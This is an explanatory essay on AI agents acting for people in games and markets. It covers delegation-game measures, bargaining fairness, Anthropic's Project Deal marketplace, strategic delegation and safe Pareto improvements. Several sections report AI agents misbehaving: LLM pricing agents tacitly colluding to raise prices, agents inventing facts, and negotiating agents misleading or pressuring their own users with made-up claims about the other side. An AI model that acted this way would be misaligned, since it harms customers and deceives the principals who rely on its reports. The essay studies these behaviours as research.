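| Individual capability | How far an agent gets from its worst response to the others towards its best | 1 |
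| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total | 1/3 |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest possible average | 0 |

The units and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can't measure alignment by subtracting one payoff table from another. Sourbut and colleagues first normalise each player's payoffs by subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of spread. Two players' normalised payoffs are then identical exactly when their preferences are.

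Each car's payoffs run from 0 to 6. We normalise them by subtracting 3 and dividing by 3, so being alone on A is worth 1, sharing A is worth 0, being alone on B is worth −1/3 and sharing B is worth −1. When the cars split up, their average normalised payoff is 1/3. A car's normalised payoff differs from the average by at most 2/3, so collective alignment is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. We use the largest difference here to keep the example simple. In their experiments, the researchers combine all the differences, because using only the largest can make preferences look completely opposed when they aren't.

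Normalising also removes information about how much is at stake. Suppose the second passenger is on her way to hospital, and every outcome matters three times as much to her as it does to the first passenger. Her car ranks every gamble as she does, so it is perfectly aligned, but its payoffs still run from 0 to 6. Two cars that cooperate perfectly to maximise their own total would score the two ways of splitting up equally. Yet sending her along A gives the passengers an average of 10, while sending her along the beachfront gives them 6, no better than the traffic jam. When alignment and capability scores are perfect, Sourbut's team can guarantee only that no other outcome would help one principal without hurting another.

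### How much can faithful agents lose?

According to one proof, principals can lose almost everything even when their agents are faithful and choose perfectly. Suppose two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each principal 0.01. Compared with mutual cooperation, each loses 98 percent of the distance between their worst and best outcomes, and by changing the payoffs we can bring the loss as close to 100 percent as we like.

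The loss can be just as large when the principals want nearly the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole number of euros from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 euros more and the higher claimant 2 euros less. If both claim 100, either would do better with 99, which pays 101. The other would then do better with 98, and so on down to 2, the only equilibrium. The owners' payoffs never differ by more than 4 euros, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, but their faithful agents would still collect 2 euros each instead of 100.

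Small mistakes can also cause large losses. Suppose two agents could get 1 each, but one chooses badly, and the most the other can get is 0.01. If each ends up with 0.009 when 0.01 was available, both have achieved 90 percent of what they could given the other's choice, but together they have lost more than 99 percent of what they could have had.

Sourbut's team combine these sources of loss in a general limit. If n is the number of principals, their average payoff falls short of the highest possible average by at most

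(4K/n) · Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(W₀ − Wₑ) + (1 − CC)(W* − W₀)] + R.

The first term covers misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, mᵢ is the spread of its principal's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure spread. In the square brackets, W* is the agents' highest possible average, W₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and Wₑ is the worst average they could settle on given the mistakes they make. CC is collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. R covers cases like the hospital trip, where the agents give the principals the wrong relative weights.

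If faithful agents make no mistakes and use their principals' own units, only the term (1 − CC)(W* − W₀) remains. With the two cars, this is (1 − 0)(4 − 3) = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose. Collective alignment limits a different gap, between the 4 they could average and the 6 they would average if each could somehow have A to themselves.

The researchers also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each. They held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. In larger games, with up to about 1,000 outcomes, the pattern was similar but the theoretical limits were looser. Because the payoffs were random, the simulations don't show which problem is most serious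 on real roads.

Estimating the measures from real behaviour is harder. Sourbut and colleagues assume that an observer sees a sample of outcomes and knows what each was worth to every agent and principal. The observer can estimate alignment fairly easily by comparing those payoffs. To estimate capability, she also needs to know what the agents could have achieved instead, so she has to see them acting both alone and together. Even then she gets only an upper limit. For collective capability, if no payoff is negative, that limit is the lowest average payoff she has seen divided by the highest. If the cars always take A together, the limit is 3/3, or 1, because she has never seen them split up. Real observers seldom know the payoffs and would have to infer them first.

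### Faithful agents at other people's expense

In the traveller's dilemma, the owners' failure to cooperate saves the airline 196 euros. The principals' average payoff doesn't count the airline or anyone else without an agent in the game. Customers benefit in the same way when shops can't stop undercutting each other.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest colluding, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

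Each unit costs the firms 1 to produce. In the equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge 1.47, but together they would make the most money if both charged 1.92. If the firms can choose only between these two prices, the researchers' demand formula gives the following profits per round.

| | Firm 2 charges 1.92 | Firm 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges 1.92 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

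For the firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma. But over many rounds, a firm that expects its rival to match a price cut has a reason to keep its price high, since cutting it would gain the firm 3 now and lose it 12 in every round of the price war that followed. If both firms charge 1.92 instead of 1.47, together they gain about 23 per round, and by the same formula their customers lose about 39.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4, 21 times for each of two prompts, and averaged the last 50 rounds. One prompt warned the agents against actions that undermine profitability. The other reminded them that lower prices usually sell more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the reminder and were higher with the warning, sometimes above 1.92, which brought profits close to the maximum.

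In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, and each firm earned 27.2 per round. On the collective capability scale, where 0 is the single-round equilibrium profit and 1 is the highest possible profit, these agents scored about 0.43. They did well by the standards of a delegation game because the people they harmed weren't principals.

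To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set prices 0.039 higher on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The agents also tended to follow their rival's price changes, more strongly with the profitability prompt. Firms can sustain high prices this way without an agreement. Telling the agents that earlier profits are better than later ones, which should make a future price war matter less, made almost no difference.

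Later studies suggest that the effect is real but depends on the model and the instructions. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability prompt, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of runs but the monopoly price in only about 5 percent. With the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical, patient agents keep prices high and that differences between agents usually weaken this collusion. A difference in model size can strengthen it, however, because the smaller model may follow the larger one's prices.

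Agents can collude over more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the markets among themselves. All these markets were simulated and much simpler than real ones. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but this does not show that the tools collude.

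### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goals fail to cooperate, like the robot that keeps left on a pavement where everyone else keeps right.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the two cars that both take A.
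- Collusion: agents cooperate when they shouldn't, like the pricing agents.

Making each agent more faithful prevents none of these problems, and a remedy for conflict can make collusion easier. If the cars could talk to each other and make binding agreements, they could share the roads better, but pricing agents with the same abilities could fix prices. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

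### Don't institutions already deal with this?

Faithful human agents cause the same problems. Two lawyers who serve their clients well can spend more on a dispute than it is worth, and loyal sales managers can fix prices. Societies respond with court rules, tolls and competition law, and one could argue that AI agents require no new measures.

A toll would help the two cars. If A costs 2 to use, a car that joins another car there gets 1, while a car that takes B alone gets 2, so the cars now split up in both pure equilibria. The passengers still average 3 after paying, and the city collects 2. The toll solves the problem here, and faithfulness only makes the cars respond to it as their passengers would. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats alignment among many agents as an organisational problem that requires shared norms and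 ways to coordinate.

Existing rules fit pricing agents less well. Competition law generally forbids agreements between competitors but allows high prices that each firm chooses independently. The agents in the experiments made no agreement, and their principals might not know what the agents were doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it said it wouldn't. A merchant who believed that answer could still end up charging collusive prices. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so the department seems unlikely to accept a merchant's ignorance as an excuse.

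Many firms may also use the same model with the same instructions, whereas human managers differ more. On the other hand, when Fish and colleagues paired their two prompts, the agent with the reminder about lower prices earned more, though both agents charged more than the competitive price. Merchants who noticed the difference in earnings would have a reason to choose the more competitive instructions.

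AI agents also give regulators some advantages. Investigators can rerun an agent from any point with different notes, which they can't do with a sales manager. They can also change its instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, an instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost. Garra found that a warning in the prompt reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them, so regulators can't count on instructions alone.

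Garra got better results by changing the market. When the simulation deducted expected legal damages from the agents' profits, prices fell close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random lowered prices further. The damages grew with the overcharge, following an analysis by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine alone doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on.

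These results support the case for institutions, but the simulated damages reduced the agents' profits without the delays of a real lawsuit. An agent that learns from each week's profits won't respond to damages that its company may have to pay in five years, unless the company subtracts the expected cost from the agent's payoffs.

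## How do AI agents bargain for different people, and who gains?

Two passengers who both want the autobahn can toss a coin for it, but most agreements have no such obvious way to share the benefits. Suppose Rosa and Sam want to rent a studio together, and each has an AI agent to negotiate the days, the rent and who gets the side with the window. If the agents reach no deal, Rosa and Sam will each rent a smaller room alone. Economists call what the parties get without a deal the disagreement point. Neither will accept less than that, so we can compare deals by how much each person gains over it. Three deals are possible.

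| | Rosa's gain | Sam's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Deal B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Deal C | 4.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 19.8 | 4.4 |

A reasonable person could defend any of three ways to choose a deal. The utilitarian solution is A, the deal with the highest sum of gains. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is B, the deal with the highest product of gains. The egalitarian solution is C, the deal that makes the smaller gain as large as possible.

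The units of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can multiply all of Sam's numbers by five. C then has the highest sum (26.5) and A the highest minimum (10), so the two rules swap their choices. The products become 100, 120 and 99, so B still has the highest. Nash proved that, if the parties can also agree to lotteries over deals, his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the choice doesn't depend on the units, the rule treats the parties alike, no available deal is better for both than the chosen one, and removing a rejected deal doesn't change the choice.

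Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) note in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that the Nash rule can make someone worse off when the available deals improve. If Deal A became worth 2.5 to Sam instead of 2, its product would rise to 25. The rule would then switch from B to A, and Sam's gain would fall from 4 to 2.5.

The result also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose a friend offers Sam a room worth 3 more to him than renting alone. His gains from the three deals fall to −1, 1 and 1.4. He now refuses A, and C beats B by 6.3 to 6. A better fallback gets Sam a better deal. Threats work by the same logic, since Rosa could benefit from making his fallback worse.

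### Two fair-minded agents that can't agree

Suppose one company trained Rosa's agent to maximise the total gain, and another trained Sam's agent to protect whoever gains less. Rosa's agent proposes A, Sam's proposes C, and each treats the other's proposal as unfair. Stastny's team call this normative disagreement. Their smallest example is a game in which two people want to go to a concert together and choose between Bach and Stravinsky.

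| | Sam chooses Bach | Sam chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Rosa chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Bach together gives the higher total payoff, while going to Stravinsky together gives the higher minimum payoff. Deciding by a coin toss that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the highest product of their payoffs. If Rosa's agent maximizes the total and Sam's maximizes the minimum, Rosa goes to Bach, Sam goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing every time they play, even though neither agent is selfish and both know the payoffs.

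Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents in four games and compared pairs that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game on a grid, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the concert game and a second grid game, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if both followed the same fairness rule, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the second grid game, some agents also mistook a partner's different fairness rule for cheating and punished the partner.

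To fix this, the researchers proposed an agent with a list of acceptable rules. If its counterpart seems to be following a different fair rule, the agent picks again at random from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating. In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

But a flexible agent, which accepts either the sum or a more equal division, ends up with the more equal division if its counterpart insists on it. Rosa would therefore do better with an agent that insisted on the sum, as long as Sam's agent didn't insist on equality. This has the same structure as the game of Chicken. Stastny's team suggest that future agents could discuss which principles to use. That would probably prevent some misunderstandings, but the agent that is easier to persuade would still be at a disadvantage.

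### What if neither side knows what the other would accept?

The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, but real buyers and sellers usually don't, and they have a reason to hide their own. Suppose Sam has a snowboard that is worth 45 euros to him and 60 to Rosa. Each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Rosa writes down an offer and Sam writes down an asking price. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, they trade halfway between the two. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 8.33 and a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 25. Rosa therefore offers 48.33 and Sam asks for 55, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 15 euros in total.

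Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no cleverer procedure can solve this problem completely. Their theorem applies when the two values are private and independent, and neither side can be certain beforehand that a trade is worthwhile. No procedure then has an equilibrium in which all of the following are true:

- the parties trade whenever the buyer values the item more, and never otherwise;
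- nobody expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider has to put in money.

The VCG payments described earlier would ensure that every worthwhile trade happens, but Rosa would pay 45 euros and Sam would receive 60, so someone else would have to cover the 15-euro difference. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure for Rosa and Sam trades only when her value exceeds his by at least 25 euros. It misses about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but those have the smallest gains, so it still captures about 84 percent of the total possible gain.

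The theorem still applies when the agents are more capable, because it concerns what the parties have a reason to reveal. It would also apply if a single AI interviewed both of them, since Rosa could understate her value to the interviewer just as she could to Sam.

In practice, private information may reduce the gains from bargaining by delaying deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain in simulated supply chains and compared them with a program that plays the theoretical equilibrium. The language models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains, but they took about three rounds on average, while the program took 1.25. With losses from delay included, the models' share fell to 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the program.

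*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI systems in the same game. Three players each hold chips of several colours. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has private values between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colours. Players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then repeated it from the same starting positions with GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a purpose-built program that updates its estimates of the other players' values after every trade.

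The purpose-built program averaged 74 to 80 percent of the best possible total, the highest of any kind of player. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents got 62 percent and groups of people 59 percent, but they bargained very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The purpose-built program requested more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused.

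Every group contained only one kind of player, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a generous agent met a greedy one. Qian and colleagues expect the greedy agent would exploit the generous one. Two generous agents may serve their principals well when they bargain with each other, but we can infer little from that about how either would do against a tougher opponent.

### A market run by agents

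Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary English on the company's Slack, and couldn't check anything with the people they represented.

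Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey.

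| Outcome | Difference if a person had the stronger model | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with deals (1–7) | 0.22 higher | No |

The average price was about 20 dollars and the median 12, so these differences are not trivial. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38. According to Anthropic, *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study in which agents haggled over real consumer products, reached similar conclusions about the effect of model size.

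When both sides have the stronger model, the two price effects almost cancel out (2.68 − 2.45 = 0.23), so most of what a stronger agent gains on price comes from the person on the other side. The extra deals are harder to interpret. A stronger agent may find good matches that a weaker one would miss, which benefits everyone involved, or it may just reach good matches before other agents do.

Anthropic warns that the price effects could be overstated if Opus agents were also better at choosing which deals to pursue. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered and traded mostly cheap items with colleagues. Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed.

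### How much does a short interview capture?

Ten minutes was enough to leave people broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them, and 46 percent said they would pay for a service like this. One agent accurately worked out its principal's taste but didn't find out what he already owned, so it bought him a duplicate of his own snowboard, which is worth much less to him than the first.

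People's instructions about bargaining style made little difference, and the prices they named seem to have mattered more. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the effect shrank to about a dollar and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

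Other experiments found larger effects of instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) studied a large competition between negotiating agents and scored the entrants' written instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions tended to be more successful, while those with more dominant instructions claimed more value within the deals they made. Anthropic sorted just 69 people's interviews into two groups, aggressive and not aggressive, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

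In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for 18,000 dollars and the buyer could get one from a dealer for 22,000, so each pair of agents had 4,000 dollars to divide. Everyone earned a larger bonus for a larger share and could test their instructions as often as they liked. The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Characteristics of the person who wrote the instructions, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about these characteristics. Using better models made little difference to these results.

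This looks like the reverse of Project Deal, where results depended on the model and not on the instructions. One possible reason is that Claude interviewed Project Deal's participants and asked follow-up questions, which may have evened out differences in how well they could brief an agent. The car buyers and sellers had to write their instructions themselves. Imas and colleagues call skill at briefing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

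Staying in touch with the agent can also help. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, 2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. In one condition, agents received a full written description of what their user wanted. In another, they had to ask the user what they wanted, could come back with more questions, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Another language model played the user.

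Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain was 7 percent if the user took part only in an opening conversation, and it disappeared if the user said only "I'll leave it to you". The written description already contained the preferences that determined users' payoffs, but agents with users bargained harder, making five offers on average instead of about three and conceding less each time.

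The gain was about 36 percent in a game over the price of one item and 26 percent in a game over how to split 100 dollars. Pan's team found no significant gain in the two games where the sides valued several items differently, so that both could benefit from a good trade. The users probably did better mainly at the other side's expense.

### What agents do where the instructions are silent

No interview covers every question that comes up in a negotiation. Agents often seem to fill the gaps by making sure they reach a deal, as the language models that gave away extra chips did. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests agents that schedule meetings and buy products for a user. Models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nearly all the tasks but often got the user a much worse outcome than was available. For example, a user who asks for a meeting next week rarely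 adds that she hates early mornings, so an agent can complete the task by booking one at 8 a.m.

Pan and colleagues found that agents also made the opposite mistake, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed requirement. This happened in about 17 percent of negotiations when agents had a user to consult, compared with 3 percent when they had only a written description. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". The mistake hardly affected what users earned.

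Agents that concede too much and agents that refuse to concede both misjudge how much of one thing their principal would give up for another. People seldom volunteer this information. An agent could ask, but it may not notice that it needs to, like the language models that guessed which bundle of items someone would prefer.

Some agents in Project Deal also invented facts. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for its slow reply and blamed a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, but a made-up deadline or rival offer could have. Laboratory games can help to show whether models also have consistent leanings of their own when they fill gaps in what they have been told.

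### Can people tell when an agent has served them badly?

A principal can tell that an agent has done badly only with some idea of what a better agent would have achieved. Participants in Project Deal had an unusually good chance to make that comparison, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. They also rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 meant fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

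Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. That may be true, but 28 people are too few to show it. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer the Opus results for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey would probably have missed a moderate preference. The fairness ratings don't show it either, because a deal can be a little worse than it might have been and still be fair.

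Outside an experiment, people see only the result of their own negotiation, and they often depend on the agent to tell them how it came about. The users in Pan's study couldn't see what the agents said to each other. A language model that read those messages and the agents' conversations with their users classified 14.3 percent of negotiations as ones in which an agent misled or improperly pressured its own user. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go any lower, which the seller had never said. Another told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead, and blamed "the system".

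The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal. Agents that misled their users earned neither more nor less than others, so a user couldn't have spotted the problem from the payout. These users were simulated, and a real person might have asked more questions. But talking to the agent is a weak check on it if the user has no other source of information.

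### When people bargain with agents

Computer scientists built agents to negotiate with people long before current language models. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes an early agent that negotiated in a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. At first it followed the game's equilibrium exactly, so it never compromised. This frustrated the people facing it, and negotiations often ended without a deal. Kraus's team then let it start with a more ambitious offer and settle for somewhat less than the equilibrium. The revised agent scored higher than people did, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two roles. In other negotiations, a later agent that learned from records of how people bargain did significantly better than people in both roles.

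People may also be reluctant to let an agent take over. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the game with coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played once with an adviser that suggested moves, once with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and once with a delegate that acted for the player. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players chose each turn whether to use the one they had. Afterwards, 44 percent said they would choose the adviser again, and 19 percent said they would choose the delegate.

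Groups with access to the delegate did best, capturing about 62 percent of the possible gains, compared with 54 percent for groups without AI in the earlier study. The adviser and the coach made no clear difference. The delegate result is tentative because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues attribute this pattern to what they call a human filter, in which people given good advice change or ignore it. Time pressure may have contributed, since the model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving people less time to think about its advice.

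Players who didn't delegate may have benefited too. When people proposed trades without help, the accepted ones created more value in the delegate games than in the adviser games. Preferring the adviser is a mistake only if money is all that matters. One participant liked the adviser because "I still have full control", and evidently valued that control even though it wasn't part of the game's payoffs.

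Delegating can have another disadvantage if the other side knows about it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person, and nobody knew their own label. Any difference in earnings therefore came from how others treated the label.

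In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less. The other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, they first offered 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. This gap lasted through all ten rounds and also appeared in deals that all three players accepted.

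Telling half of the groups that the AI players were acting on behalf of a person made almost no difference. The gap was £0.148 per round in these groups and £0.160 in the groups that thought the AI was acting for itself, though Godazgar and colleagues couldn't quite rule out a small effect. They also can't say whether people expected an AI to accept less or cared less about what it got. The delegates in Zhu's experiment didn't face this gap because the other players couldn't see who was using one.

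## Should an agent ever be given preferences its owner does not share?

If nobody else reacts to what an agent wants, its owner does best with an agent that shares her preferences exactly. But other players often do. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that an extortionist may do well to hire a thug who enjoys violence. The extortionist might not bother to carry out a threat once it has failed, but his victims will believe that the thug would. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for deliberately choosing an agent whose preferences differ from one's own.

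### An agent that ignores costs

John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied the idea to competing firms. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 15 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. Each owner has an agent that decides how much to produce. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first firm's profit is

(12 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁.

When the rival produces q₂, an agent that maximises profit produces (12 − q₂)/2, while one that maximises revenue ignores the cost and produces (15 − q₂)/2.

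Two profit-maximising agents produce 4 units each, and each firm earns 16. If the first owner tells her agent to maximise revenue instead, it produces 6 units. The rival's agent's best response is to cut its output to 3, since producing more would push the price down further. The first firm now earns 18 and the second 9. If both owners choose revenue, each firm produces 5 units and earns 10.

| | Firm 2 maximises profit | Firm 2 maximises revenue |
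|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 maximises profit | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Firm 1 maximises revenue | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Choosing the agent's preferences is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more by choosing revenue, whatever the other does. But when both choose revenue, each earns 10, compared with 16 if both choose profit. Owners do only slightly better if they can mix the two goals. In equilibrium, each then puts 80 percent of the weight on revenue and 20 percent on profit, and earns 11.52. Customers benefit when both agents maximise revenue, because the price falls from 7 to 5.

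The owner gains only if the second firm can observe the instruction and produces less in response. If the second firm doesn't know about the instruction, its agent goes on producing 4. The revenue-maximising agent then produces 5.5, and its owner earns 13.75, less than the 16 she would have earned with a faithful agent.

The instruction also has to be binding. Once the second firm has cut its output to 3, the first owner would earn 20.25 if she had secretly told her agent to maximise profit instead. A rival who suspects a secret second instruction will ignore the public one. An owner could publish a software agent's instructions, but the rival would still have to check that the agent is using them.

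The kind of false preference that helps an owner depends on the game. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms choose prices instead of quantities, owners want less aggressive agents, because a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own.

### Keeping the dispute but not the war

In the duopoly, one owner gains at the other's expense. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for changes to agents' preferences that can't leave any of their principals worse off. In their main example, two countries claim the same desert, and each appoints a representative who decides whether to demand it or yield. Each representative can also choose whether to send an army. Sending one is always better for a country, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. With both armies in place, the payoffs are:

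| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they go to war. This is a version of Chicken, and each country may expect the other to yield.

Suppose the countries agree to leave their armies at home. If both representatives demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. The other outcomes are worth the same as before. But a representative who knows this will always demand the desert, because that is now the better choice whatever the other does. Each country then gets 1 for certain, so a country that had expected 2 would refuse to take part.

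Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving the representatives a false preference. The countries tell them to treat two unarmed demands as if they were a war, worth −3. The representatives then face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. The outcome is unchanged if they would have shared the desert or one would have yielded, but if they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless standoff.

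A change of this kind is called a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves every principal at least as well off as the default would have, however the agents would have played. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, for example, each side makes a demand a quarter of the time and the countries average 0.75. With the new instructions they average 1. But the countries don't need to predict how the agents would play to see that the new instructions can't leave them worse off.

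The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that agents never choose an action if another is better whatever the others do, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that agents play two games the same way if the payoff tables match, apart from the arbitrary units and zero points. The second assumption is open to doubt because agents might be bolder when they know that nobody will die, and people coordinate on options that stand out for reasons not reflected in the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if such context matters, it belongs in the description of the game, and the new game would have to preserve it.

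Each country's instruction must be visible, binding and conditional on the other's. Otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. An instruction might read, "If the other country's instruction is like this one, play the unarmed game; otherwise send the army and demand the desert." Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium when principals choose instructions of this kind, provided that each principal expects at least as much by default as it would get if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

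Many games have no safe Pareto improvement if the players can only restrict their agents' actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also allow players to pay each other. In one version of Chicken, a combination of payments and agreed actions moves every outcome halfway towards a payoff of 5 for each player. The payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −2, and the payoff from swerving alone rises from 1 to 3. The game's structure stays the same, so two drivers can both accept the change even if each expects the other to swerve. In randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common.

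### Threatening to burn money

The same idea applies to threats. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on hostile advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. If Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertising, she can threaten to burn the money instead.

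Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $150, and the advertising would cost him $300. His agent gives in to 60 percent of threats, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails.

| | Threat of advertising | Threat to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's average loss | $240 | $120 |
| Alice's average gain | $50 | $50 |

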